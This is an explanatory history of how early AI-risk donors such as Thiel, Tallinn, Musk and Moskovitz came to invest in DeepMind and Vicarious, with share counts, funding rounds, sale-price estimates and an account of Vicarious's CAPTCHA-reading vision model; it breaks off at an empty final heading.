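# Early AI-risk donors as investors in DeepMind and Vicarious

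## The donors, the two companies and how a start-up stake works

Between 2010 and 2014, a handful of wealthy technology investors bought shares in two start-ups, DeepMind in London and Vicarious in California. Both were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Some of these investors believed AGI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and gave money to a charity working on this danger, which people in the field usually call AI risk.

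Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested in both companies, and so did Elon Musk. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, invested in DeepMind. Good Ventures, set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Vicarious. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and it became one of the world's leading AI laboratories, which is why critics still accuse these investors of speeding up the race they feared. Whether the accusation is fair depends partly on what the investors believed when they invested, and partly on what a minority share in a start-up lets its owner do.

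### AI risk around 2010

Few people took AI risk seriously in 2010. The main organisation working on it was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian charity renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Followers of GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, had asked several times whether the Institute deserved donations. GiveWell's reply, *Singularity Summit* (2010), suggests how little information outsiders had, since it was based on two blogs and a conversation with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

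The Institute's case came mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist on its staff. A computer program pursues whatever goal its programmers give it, including the parts they got wrong. Even without malice, a program that surpassed people in every area, and could rewrite itself to become more capable still, would be better at pursuing a slightly wrong goal than people would be at stopping it. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* gives the standard illustration, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of a machine ordered to make as many paper clips as possible. It might decide that the atoms in human bodies would be more useful as raw material. On this view, the programmers have to get the goal right before the machine becomes powerful, and the goal has to stay right as the machine changes. The Institute called an AI that met this standard "friendly". Its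 staff told GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2011) that one of its main research questions was how to design a program that could keep rewriting itself without changing its ultimate goal.

The staff estimated that the whole operation cost about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Vassar $60,000, and most of the visiting fellows worked for room and board. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The Institute had depended on a few donors before. *SIAI* (2011), by a prospective donor who went through the Institute's tax filings, reports that Thiel and two others gave $323,000 between them in 2007, and that the charity did not have enough in the bank to cover a year's spending.

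Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's survival. But he doubted that the Institute had the right team, and pointed out that the people best placed to judge its arguments were more or less ignoring them. He suggested that it prove itself by selling something useful and harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff were wary of this. They said that knowledge that helped anyone build AGI might help the wrong people build it first, which would work directly against the Institute's mission.

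The Institute's mission, though, was to get friendly AI built before unfriendly AI. Its staff described their work as groundwork for a project to build it, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. So a donor in 2010 could have seen funding AGI development as compatible with working on AI risk. SMU's *Peter Thiel*, a biography on the university's website, describes him as funding the Institute's "artificial intelligence research" and does not mention risk. The disagreement was over who should build AGI and how many teams should try. Shane Legg, soon to co-found DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that the Institute seemed to be relying entirely on one heavily constrained design, and that this would almost certainly fail. He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop the ones that stalled, and concentrate on safety once one of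 them started making serious progress.

### The four investors

Thiel co-founded PayPal in 1998, made the first outside investment in Facebook in 2004, and then co-founded Founders Fund. He was giving to the Singularity Institute by 2006, the year he helped it start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his foundation as a past supporter whose gifts eventually totaled $1,627,000. Before DeepMind existed, he was already an established donor to the Institute, and probably its most important one.

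Tallinn was also a donor, on a smaller scale. He had sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, read one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, and spent most of a year reading the rest. In about 2009 the two men talked for four hours in a café in Millbrae, California, and afterwards Tallinn wrote the Institute a cheque for $5,000. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn then spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal and did not find one. The Millbrae meeting took place before DeepMind was founded, so Kahn (2020) is wrong to say, in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry about AI.

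Musk, by contrast, invested in DeepMind before he made his large gifts. He was already running the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla when he met DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in 2012. Hassabis told him that machines might become superintelligent and dispose of humanity. According to Time's *THE CONTROL KEY* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk thought about this in silence for almost a minute, then promptly put $5 million into DeepMind so that he could monitor it. In January 2015, a year after Google had bought DeepMind, he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts charity that Tallinn had co-founded.

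Moskovitz had no record of giving to AI-risk work when he invested. He and Cari Tuna, then his fiancée, were new to philanthropy. GiveWell first met them in 2011, and Karnofsky's *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) described their foundation as new and planning to give substantial amounts eventually. By August 2012 Moskovitz had already taken part in one Vicarious funding round, led by Founders Fund, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz* (2012). The AI-risk grants came years later through Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that he and Tuna largely fund. An early grant gave MIRI $500,000, despite Open Philanthropy's "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. By April 2026 MIRI put its total funding from Open Philanthropy at $15.9 million, nearly ten times what Thiel's foundation gave.

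The description "AI-risk donors who invested in AGI companies" is accurate for Thiel and Tallinn, who were already donors when they invested. Musk and Moskovitz invested first and donated later.

### DeepMind and Vicarious

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had finished a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London the year before. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and was familiar with the danger of what they meant to build. The company began on 23 September 2010 under the placeholder name Friars 2022 Limited and became DeepMind on 15 November, according to the British company register (Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*). Google bought it for around $600 million a little over three years later.

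D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in the same year in the San Francisco Bay Area. Phoenix had been entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, a post in which a venture capital firm gives someone a place to work while they decide what company to start. George, who had a doctorate from Stanford, had co-founded Numenta, which modelled its software on the brain, as Vicarious went on to do. Vicarious's research first produced a vision system that interpreted photographs, which the founders presented as a step towards software that could "think and learn like a human" (Vicarious (2012)).

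DeepMind and Vicarious were both capabilities companies, meaning their main work was making AI more powerful, whatever they did about safety. They also had much more money than the Singularity Institute. Musk's $5 million would have paid the Institute's bills for ten years at the 2011 rate, and the $15 million Vicarious raised in August 2012 would have covered thirty years.

### How a start-up stake works

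A start-up with no revenue raises money to pay its staff by selling new shares, usually in a series of funding rounds. Some early money comes from individuals ("angels") or small funds, and the rounds after that are called Series A, B, C and so on. An investor's stake is the fraction of the company they own.

Suppose the founders of a company hold 800,000 shares. In the Series A, an investor pays £1 million for 200,000 new shares, at £5 each. The investor now owns 20 percent of the million shares, and at that price the whole company is worth £5 million. The £1 million goes to the company, which spends it on researchers and computers.

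A year later the work is going well, and the company raises £5 million by selling 250,000 new shares to somebody else at £20 each. The first investor still has 200,000 shares, but there are now 1,250,000 in total, so the stake has been diluted from 20 percent to 16. The shares have risen in value from £1 million to £4 million, but they now give the investor a smaller say in the company. To stay at 20 percent, the first investor would have had to buy 50,000 of the new shares for another £1 million. An investor who wants to keep his influence over a successful start-up has to keep buying shares at rising prices. DeepMind issued new shares on eleven dates between December 2010 and December 2013, according to Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, and each issue diluted every shareholder who did not buy enough of the new shares to keep the same percentage.

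Now suppose a larger firm buys the whole company for £100 million, or £80 a share. The first investor receives £16 million and has no further connection with the company. The buyer's money goes to the shareholders this time, and none of it to the laboratory. (Real contracts complicate the sums, mostly by giving investors a class of share that gets paid before the founders' shares do.)

An investor with a 16 percent stake cannot give the company orders. Shareholders vote on a few large matters, such as issuing shares or changing the company's constitution. In Britain some of those votes need a 75 percent majority, so a holding of more than a quarter, called a blocking minority, can stop them. The directors make the other big decisions, and each normally has one vote, regardless of how many shares they or their backers hold. Large investors often negotiate a board seat when they invest. DeepMind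 registered Luke Nosek of Founders Fund as a director in April 2011, and Tallinn in January 2012. A director sees the company's plans and can argue about them, but must by law act for the company as a whole, which limits how far he can use the position for a cause of his own. Investors without a seat may negotiate information rights, a contractual promise that the company will send them accounts, plans or reports. Whatever else they learn depends on their relationship with the founders.

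### Gifts, personal stakes and funds

Donors to a charity get no ownership or financial return. They can attach conditions to the money or stop giving, and the charity has to spend what it receives on its stated purpose. Shareholders own part of a company and gain when its value rises. This is awkward for investors worried about AI risk, because a company developing AI capabilities becomes more valuable as it gets closer to building what worries them. But they may also get back several times what they invested, and can then give that money away.

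An investor can also donate to a company he partly owns. Tallinn's investment firm held just under 9 percent of Faculty, a London AI company, when he gave it cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in two instalments, in 2018 and 2020. Kahn reports that the gift paid for safety research. Tallinn received no extra shares in return, though any gift to a company partly benefits its owners.

Musk put his own $5 million into DeepMind, so he would have borne the cost himself if he had held the shares forever or turned down a good offer because he distrusted the buyer. Founders Fund, however, is a venture fund. Such funds invest mostly on behalf of outside clients, typically institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and their partners take a fee and a share of the profits. The partners owe those clients an honest attempt at a good return, and since a fund usually lasts about ten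 years, they also have to sell eventually. A partner with strong private views about AI risk can act on them when choosing between investments that look equally profitable, but he can't very well give up his clients' gains to do so.

Press reports that "Thiel" invested in DeepMind don't distinguish between his foundation and his venture fund. His foundation gave to the Singularity Institute, while Founders Fund owned about 27 percent of DeepMind at the time of the sale, based on the share counts in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Founders Fund therefore had the largest outside stake in either company for which there are good figures, and it was the investor with the least freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

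The Vicarious investment came from Good Ventures LLC, a for-profit firm. Moskovitz founded it with a promise to donate all its earnings to the Good Ventures Foundation, so any profit from the investment would go to charity.

### Timeline, 2009 to 2015

- About 2009: Tallinn meets Yudkowsky and makes his first gift to the Singularity Institute. Legg proposes backing several AGI teams at once.
- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind, which issues new shares on 22 December. Phoenix and George found Vicarious.
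- April 2011: DeepMind registers Nosek as a director.
- January 2012: DeepMind registers Tallinn as a director.
- 2012: Musk invests in DeepMind. Tallinn co-founds the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, with close to $200,000.
- August 2012: Vicarious announces its $15 million Series A, and Moskovitz joins its board.
- January 2014: Google announces that it is buying DeepMind.
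- 2014: Musk, by now a shareholder in Vicarious too, joins the advisory board of CSER. In October he tells students at MIT that AI is probably humanity's biggest existential threat.
- January 2015: Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.
- May 2015: Musk meets President Obama alone and urges him to regulate AI, according to Time.

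## How DeepMind raised its money, 2009 to 2013

### Legg's plan for funding AGI

In a 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI", Shane Legg proposed a venture capital firm that would back several AGI teams. He had the impression that the Singularity Institute considered AGI so dangerous to build that only a single, centrally coordinated project working towards a provably correct design had any hope of producing something safe.

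In Legg's plan, the parent organisation would develop general ideas about AGI safety from the start, but leave the detailed work until one of its teams was making serious progress. This is reasonable if making a machine safe depends heavily on how the machine works. But it means somebody has to spend years making AI more capable before the detailed safety work can start. The parent organisation also has to recognise serious progress and still have enough control over the team to change its direction. An organisation that owned its teams might manage that, but it would be much harder for an outside investor with a minority stake.

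Nobody built the organisation Legg had described. Thiel came closest, probably unintentionally, because his venture fund backed two AGI companies and his foundation gave money to the Singularity Institute. But neither the fund nor the foundation was responsible for steering the companies towards safety.

Legg co-founded one of the teams with Hassabis, who held nearly the opposite view of how many there should be. A review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, reports that Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers together on a single team, in a kind of Manhattan Project.

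### The approach to Thiel

Hassabis was 34 in 2010 and had already run one company, a London games studio called Elixir. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Elixir failed because Hassabis demanded too much of his engineers. Hassabis looked for DeepMind's funding in California, after struggling to raise money for Elixir in the late 1990s. One London venture capitalist had taken him to lunch, given him far too much to drink, and offered him a job as a currency trader.

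Thiel had helped found the Singularity Summit, so it was an obvious place to start, and Legg knew some of the people there. According to another *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography, on the blog Millicosm, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI companies, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. DeepMind therefore met its first major investor through the main theorist of AI risk, whose colleagues at the Institute were wary of helping anyone build AGI.

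Hassabis had once been the world's second-best under-14 chess player, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. He told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to use chess as his "unique hook". At a party in Thiel's San Francisco town house, he saw a chessboard in the living room and got Thiel talking about the bishop and the knight. Players usually count the two pieces as equal in value, although a bishop can cross the whole board in one move and a knight moves only a short distance. The knight can jump over other pieces and eventually reach any square, whereas the bishop is confined to squares of one colour. Much of chess strategy is judging which of the two is better in a given position.

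Thiel agreed to see Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). In Mallaby's slightly different version, Hassabis made the remark about the bishop and the knight at the Summit itself, and Thiel then invited him to the house. In both versions, Hassabis did not mention the company in the first conversation and pitched it the following day. Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest during that first pitch.

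Founders Fund invested £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million, in DeepMind. Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute were smaller. The Institute's staff reported receiving $250,000 from him in a year, about a ninth of the DeepMind investment, and his foundation's gifts eventually totalled $1,627,000.

According to Mallaby, Founders Fund invested about $2 million for 50 percent of DeepMind, a sum he calls derisively small. At that price, the company was worth about $4 million, including the new money.

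The founders did better on location. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Pulse quotes Hassabis as saying that Thiel had never invested outside the United States then, and perhaps not even outside the West Coast, because he thought nobody could build a big technology company anywhere else. A third *Book Review*, in a newsletter about AI books, says Thiel compared investing in British AI to investing in Cambodia. The case for London was that DeepMind could quietly hire the best researchers in Europe. Hassabis also wanted to prove that someone could build an ambitious technology company in Britain. Thiel gave way, although Hassabis had no other serious offer to use as leverage.

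According to the LessWrong *Book review* that describes Hassabis's hopes for a single team, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because so few other people would have invested in it. Venture capitalists often look for such bets, since a company that everyone admires is already expensive. This reason is commercial and has nothing to do with AI risk. Thiel's history as a donor explains how DeepMind's founders met him, but it is weaker evidence about why he invested.

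### How scarce other money was in 2010

Mallaby says that Hassabis had "no plan B" because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. Metz and colleagues also say that few people were interested in AI, after half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain.

Mallaby's account relies heavily on interviews with Hassabis, and founders tend to like to tell stories in which almost nobody believed in them. But there is some independent evidence from the time. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who led an AGI project called OpenCog, described his own finances in *what would it take to move rapidly* (October 2010). His company, Novamente, funded a small amount of work on OpenCog through commercial projects that happened to require improvements to the same software. AGI enthusiasts often asked him what it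 would take to go faster, and whether he needed something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He described the smallest team that could make reasonably fast progress, and added that his answer had hardly changed in five years and that he did not expect it to change much in the next five.

So Goertzel had known for years what he wanted, and was still getting by on side jobs. His difficulties make it easier to believe that a team with no product and a distant goal had very few people to ask for money. They don't prove that nobody would have funded Hassabis, since investors may have disliked OpenCog in particular.

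Vicarious is the main evidence that DeepMind could have raised money elsewhere. It started in the same year with a similar ambition and had raised $15 million by August 2012. But Founders Fund had led an earlier Vicarious round, so the two companies relied partly on the same investor. Moskovitz was a new source of money, and his investment shows that by 2012 at least one other billionaire would fund AGI research. In 2010 DeepMind probably could have found another investor eventually, though it might have raised less money or faced a long delay. It is hard to say more because there is no record of a series of other investors turning Hassabis down that year.

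### The later rounds

Judging by filings at Companies House, DeepMind's share issues fall into three groups. The first was in December 2010 and February 2011, the second between December 2011 and March 2012, and the third in March, April, June and December 2013. The filings do not label the rounds, but the groups fit reasonably well with Series A, B and C. Some of the smaller issues may have gone to staff or advisers.

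Tallinn came in with the second group. His investment fund took no part in the Series A but invested in the Series B and Series C, and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. Writers sometimes name him alongside Thiel as one of the people who got DeepMind started, which he has corrected himself. The filings support his account. On 27 January 2012, DeepMind registered him as a director and filed the paperwork for shares it had issued on 28 December 2011.

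When Tallinn invested, DeepMind was more than a year old and had already spent some of Thiel's money on staff and research. His fund helped keep the company going but did not start it, which matters for judging his responsibility.

Musk, like Tallinn, invested after the first round, and his connection to DeepMind came through Thiel. About two years after the first investment, Hassabis met Musk at a conference organised by Founders Fund. The fund had also invested in SpaceX, and Hassabis arranged a tour of SpaceX's headquarters. Over lunch there, Hassabis told Musk that a superintelligent machine could follow people to Mars, and soon afterwards Musk invested $5 million. Metz and colleagues report that in doing so Musk broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

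The size of Musk's holding makes the $5 million figure more credible. He had 505,051 shares when Google bought the company. Five million dollars divided by 505,051 is almost exactly $9.90, which looks very much like the price of a share in a single purchase. (This assumes that DeepMind did not split or combine its shares afterwards.)

DeepMind had at least one more substantial outside investor, Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests for the billionaire Li Ka-shing. MrWeb, a trade news site, named it among the backers at the time of the sale. Horizons was an ordinary technology investor from outside the circle around the Singularity Institute, which suggests that DeepMind's appeal had by then spread beyond people with a prior interest in AGI. The size of its investment has not been made public.

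### Thiel stops investing

In late 2012 Thiel declined to put more money into DeepMind. He thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to the LessWrong review, which calls the second reason bizarre for that date. Mallaby says Thiel's partners at Founders Fund wanted to know where the product was. Hassabis felt that he was working on the biggest invention in human history and that asking about a product missed the point.

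The partners' question was fair, since a venture fund usually lasts only about ten years and, by Mallaby's account, the first AI product was further off than that in 2010. By the time Google became interested, DeepMind had a system that learned to play old Atari video games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, though selling it would not have earned much. Metz and colleagues say that a demonstration of the system won over Google's co-founder Larry Page.

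A rough calculation supports the complaint about the price. If Founders Fund bought its entire final holding of 4,490,487 shares with the first $2.25 million, it paid about 50 cents a share. Musk paid about $9.90, nearly twenty times as much. At his price, another 1 percent of the company (by the January 2014 share count) would have cost about $1.6 million, compared with the $2.25 million Founders Fund had paid for its whole original stake. If the fund bought some of its shares later, the first ones cost more than 50 cents each and the price rose less steeply, but the low price of 2010 was still no longer available.

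"Too mainstream" also makes some sense, because large technology companies were competing for AI researchers. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognised everyday objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three $12 million to join it. Hinton turned this down and organised an auction between Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while the offers were still going up, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

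The price paid for three researchers was thus about twenty times Founders Fund's first investment in DeepMind. An investor who liked to buy what others ignored could reasonably conclude that he was too late.

The new enthusiasm helped DeepMind but also made researchers more expensive, and most of the money belonged to large companies that wanted to own an AI team outright. By the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind. Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising, and according to the LessWrong review, funds gradually tightened, which eventually led to the sale.

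By 2013 plenty of rich companies took DeepMind seriously, which no one had in 2010, but it needed investors who would pay for years of expensive research and leave it independent. The same review points out that OpenAI and Anthropic raised enough money as independent companies, and concludes that this was possible but hard. They raised most of it years later, when AI had achieved much more, so their success doesn't tell us much about what Hassabis could have raised in 2013.

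DeepMind kept raising money after Thiel's refusal. It issued shares on several dates in 2013, including 2 December, less than two months before Google announced the purchase. Tallinn's fund took part in the last round, and others must have bought shares too, because Founders Fund's percentage had fallen substantially by the time of the sale.

### Who owned DeepMind in January 2014

Business Insider's count of the shareholder register, republished by Pulse, lists the main holdings at the time of the sale. DeepMind had issued 16,406,358 shares.

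| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4 |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3 |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5 |
| Elon Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 6,358,011 | 38.8 |

Founders Fund was DeepMind's largest single shareholder, with 27.4 percent of the shares, but press accounts have both overstated and understated its stake. The three founders together had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7 percent, and they may also have held options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price and would have raised their share further. Pulse's article opens by claiming that the fund owned more shares than "all three" of the founders, but it only owned more than any one of them. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* described both Founders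 Fund and Musk's trust as small investors, but only Musk's holding was small.

The table also gives some support to Mallaby's claim that the first cheque bought half of DeepMind. Founders Fund has 47 percent of the shares that it and the three founders hold between them. This is roughly what one would expect if the fund and the founders had split the company almost evenly in 2010 and bought few shares afterwards, while new shareholders diluted them all. But there are other possible explanations. For example, the founders may have received more shares later, or Founders Fund may have bought a few in the Series B.

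Founders Fund, Musk and Tallinn, the investors who had already given to AI-risk work or later did, together held about 31.5 percent of DeepMind. Nearly all of that belonged to Founders Fund, while Tallinn held 1 percent. Shareholders other than these investors and the founders held almost 38 percent. They included Horizons Ventures and presumably some employees, so not all of that stake was outside investment, but it is large enough to show that DeepMind had support beyond a few worried billionaires. Those billionaires mattered most at the beginning, when £1.4 million could buy something like half the company.

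### What the stakes fetched

Google did not disclose what it paid, and early reports varied. MrWeb gave a range of $400 million to $500 million, and Dawn's *Google buys artificial intelligence startup in UK* (2014) put the price at $500 million. City A.M. reported £400 million, which Mallaby converts to $658 million. Metz and colleagues say Google offered $650 million. The higher figures are probably nearer the truth, since Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length, and Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for their history.

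At a sale price of $650 million, each of DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares was worth about $39.62. Founders Fund's holding would have brought in about $178 million, Musk's about $20 million, and Tallinn's stake of roughly 1 percent about $6.5 million. If the price was $400 million, Founders Fund would have received about $109 million and Musk about $12 million.

If the higher price is right, Musk roughly quadrupled his money in a couple of years and made a profit of about $15 million. That was more than the $10 million he gave to the Future of Life Institute a year later.

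Founders Fund did far better. If the first cheque paid for all of its shares, it got back about 79 times what it put in. The true multiple may be lower, because the fund may have bought more shares before Thiel lost interest in late 2012. Most of the $178 million would have gone to the fund's clients, but the sum was more than a hundred times everything Thiel's foundation ever gave to the Singularity Institute and its successor.

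These sums assume that Google paid the same amount for every share and there were no options. If employees held options that turned into shares at the sale, each existing share was worth less. DeepMind also changed its share rights shortly before the sale, in a filing that Companies House dates to 19 December 2013, so some shareholders may have received more per share than others.

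## Vicarious, its backers and what became of it

Scott Phoenix had an easier route to Peter Thiel than Demis Hassabis did, because he already worked at Founders Fund. He and Dileep George launched Vicarious in February 2011 with money from the fund, Moskovitz and a few others. They hoped to reach human-level AI by imitating the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, movement and language. In Scientific American's 2013 article *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*, Phoenix describes the neocortex as a simple circuit repeated many times. The company started with vision because, if he was right, software that reproduced the circuit well enough to see might later learn to handle movement and language.

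### How the software read CAPTCHAs

Vicarious tested its software on CAPTCHAs, the images of warped letters that websites ask visitors to read and type to prove they are human. People find them fairly easy, but computers struggle because letters can bend, lean, touch or cover each other in far more ways than anyone could collect as examples.

Most researchers were turning to deep learning, which passes an image through many layers of simple units and adjusts the connections between them until the network gives the right answers. George explained in WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017) that a network might learn A and B from hundreds of thousands of pictures of each and still have trouble with an A that overlapped a B, unless its training had included such images.

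Vicarious called its alternative the Recursive Cortical Network. According to Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), the network started with assumptions about the visual world, as the company believed the brain does. It treated an image as objects in front of a background, and an object's outline as separate from its surface. During training, it built a model of each letter's shape. Given a new image, it searched for the combination of known letters that best accounted for all the pixels. If part of an A was missing, for instance, it could infer that a B was covering it. It could therefore read crowded letters after training only on single ones.

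In October 2013, Vicarious (2013) announced success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. The usual standard for breaking a CAPTCHA is a 1 percent success rate, since a program can keep trying. But the 90 percent may have referred to single letters. The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013) reproduced the company's chart with a caption that gives the accuracy per character. A program that reads each letter correctly 90 percent of the time will solve a six-letter CAPTCHA about 53 percent of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

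Other scientists wanted more evidence than the video Vicarious had released. Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 such claims in ten years. Yann LeCun of New York University pointed out that other groups with impressive results had published them and used standard tests, so that people could compare methods. George replied that writing papers made researchers think one year ahead, whereas Vicarious wanted to think much further ahead. Phoenix added that he did not want to give spammers ideas. According to Gizmodo, critics also complained that the software failed on checkerboard backgrounds and on letters outside the Roman alphabet.

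Vicarious eventually published *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (George, Lehrach, Kansky and colleagues, 2017) in *Science* and released a version of the code. A single model solved 66.6 percent of Google's CAPTCHAs, 64.4 percent of BotDetect's, 57.4 percent of Yahoo's and 57.1 percent of PayPal's. These are presumably rates for whole CAPTCHAs, because the company compared them with the 1 percent standard. The model reached 90 percent only when the researchers tuned it to one style. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, it beat deep neural networks and was 300 times more efficient with training data.

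The breakthrough was real, though the 2013 announcement had made it sound more general than it was. The company's larger bet, against deep learning, went badly. In 2017 it was still warning people not to mistake deep learning's successes with games and photographs for progress towards general intelligence, and many researchers agreed. But today's leading AI systems are deep neural networks trained with huge amounts of data and computing power, which is more or less what Phoenix had dismissed in 2013 as "brute force".

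### The funding rounds

Vicarious had no product and did not expect one for years, so it needed patient investors. Phoenix told the news site TechCrunch in 2012 that he had been lucky to find some. He said his talk of using AI to help humanity thrive was "very different from the language that a lot of other investors speak".

A reader posted that article on the forum LessWrong, where many people followed the Singularity Institute's work. In the discussion, *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, somebody asked how Thiel reconciled the investment with his support for the Institute. One person replied that he didn't. Others guessed that he thought AGI was a long way off, that he saw the Institute as a hedge, or that a share would give him influence over the company's direction. Another reader assumed that Thiel was rich enough to invest a million in anything he found interesting. Several doubted that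 Vicarious was building AGI.

By 2014 Vicarious had much less trouble finding investors. Google had just bought DeepMind, and some of the best-known people in technology invested in Vicarious's next round, as did the actor Ashton Kutcher.

| Date | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---:|---|
| February 2011 | $5 million | Founders Fund (lead), Moskovitz, Adam D'Angelo, Felicis Ventures, Joe Lonsdale |
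| August 2012 | $15 million | Good Ventures (lead), Founders Fund, Open Field Capital |
| March 2014 | $40 million | Formation 8 (lead), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Ashton Kutcher |
| Later in 2014 | $12 million | Jeff Bezos, Jerry Yang, Janus Friis, Marc Benioff |
| 2017 | $50 million | Khosla Ventures (lead) |

The amounts come mainly from *Vicarious*, an entry on a Spanish government website about start-ups, which does not date the rounds or name the investors. Matching the $5 million to the 2011 launch and the $12 million to Bezos's group is so far an inference, but it fits the other evidence. Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming* gives $20 million for the first two rounds together, although it places both in 2012. VentureBeat put the total at $60 million after the March 2014 round. *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015) put it at $70 million the following January, which is about right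 if the extra $12 million had arrived by then.

Phoenix refused to tell Entrepreneur whether Musk had taken part. Musk soon confirmed on CNBC that he had, and said he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not looking for a return.

The published totals after 2017 are harder to reconcile. Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* reported $122 million, exactly the sum of the rounds in the table. PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investments, put the total at $138 million, which may include some of the smaller deals that the Spanish list mentions without amounts. The company claimed "over $150M" in March 2020 and later, on its last home page, "over $250M". If both company figures are right, it took in roughly $100 million in its last two years of independence.

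Early money from Founders Fund and Good Ventures made up a small part of the $250 million total. The first two rounds came to $20 million, or 8 percent, and other investors supplied some of that. It is unclear how much of the $40 million raised in 2014 was Musk's. As with DeepMind, the early backers mattered because their money kept the company going until it had something to show people like Zuckerberg.

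### Moskovitz's seat and the company's legal form

Moskovitz joined Vicarious's board with the 2012 round and said that year that the technology could improve all lives and revolutionise every industry. In October 2013, still a director, he said that the company was "at the forefront of building the first truly intelligent machines" and warned people not to underestimate the CAPTCHA result. He mentioned no danger in either statement. The company's last home page still listed him under "directors and advisors", so he seems to have kept some role for most of its life, though not necessarily his board seat.

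Cari Tuna came closer to discussing risk when she said in Vicarious's funding announcement that it was "essential that the right people bring this technology into the world", and that Phoenix and George shared her foundation's mission to help humanity thrive. This suggests that she thought it mattered who built AGI. But she was vouching for the founders' motives, while people worried about AI risk mostly feared that well-meaning programmers would get an AI's goal slightly wrong.

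Good Ventures lists Vicarious alongside a fund for dementia research and Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based meat. This suggests that Moskovitz and Tuna saw the investment as a way of doing good, and not just as a source of profit for their foundation. They did not make AI risk a priority for their giving until 2016, when Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The post puts the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and warns that funders in this area could easily do harm while trying to do good. By then Moskovitz had been a Vicarious shareholder for about five years.

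Vicarious's legal form looks, at first, like a safeguard. The company was a flexible purpose corporation (the "FPC" in its full name, Vicarious FPC Inc), a type of Californian company that can pursue a benefit to society even at the expense of profit. This gave its directors more room to give up profit for the public good than directors of an ordinary company, who might have to justify that choice to angry shareholders.

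Vicarious's corporate form gave it room to put safety first but did not commit it to any particular precaution. How far the form binds a company depends on the purpose it adopts, and the purpose Phoenix described in public, helping humanity thrive, is compatible with building human-level AI as fast as possible. According to Scientific American, the form let the company take a very long view. That was useful because Phoenix did not expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028.

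### What the founders said about AI risk

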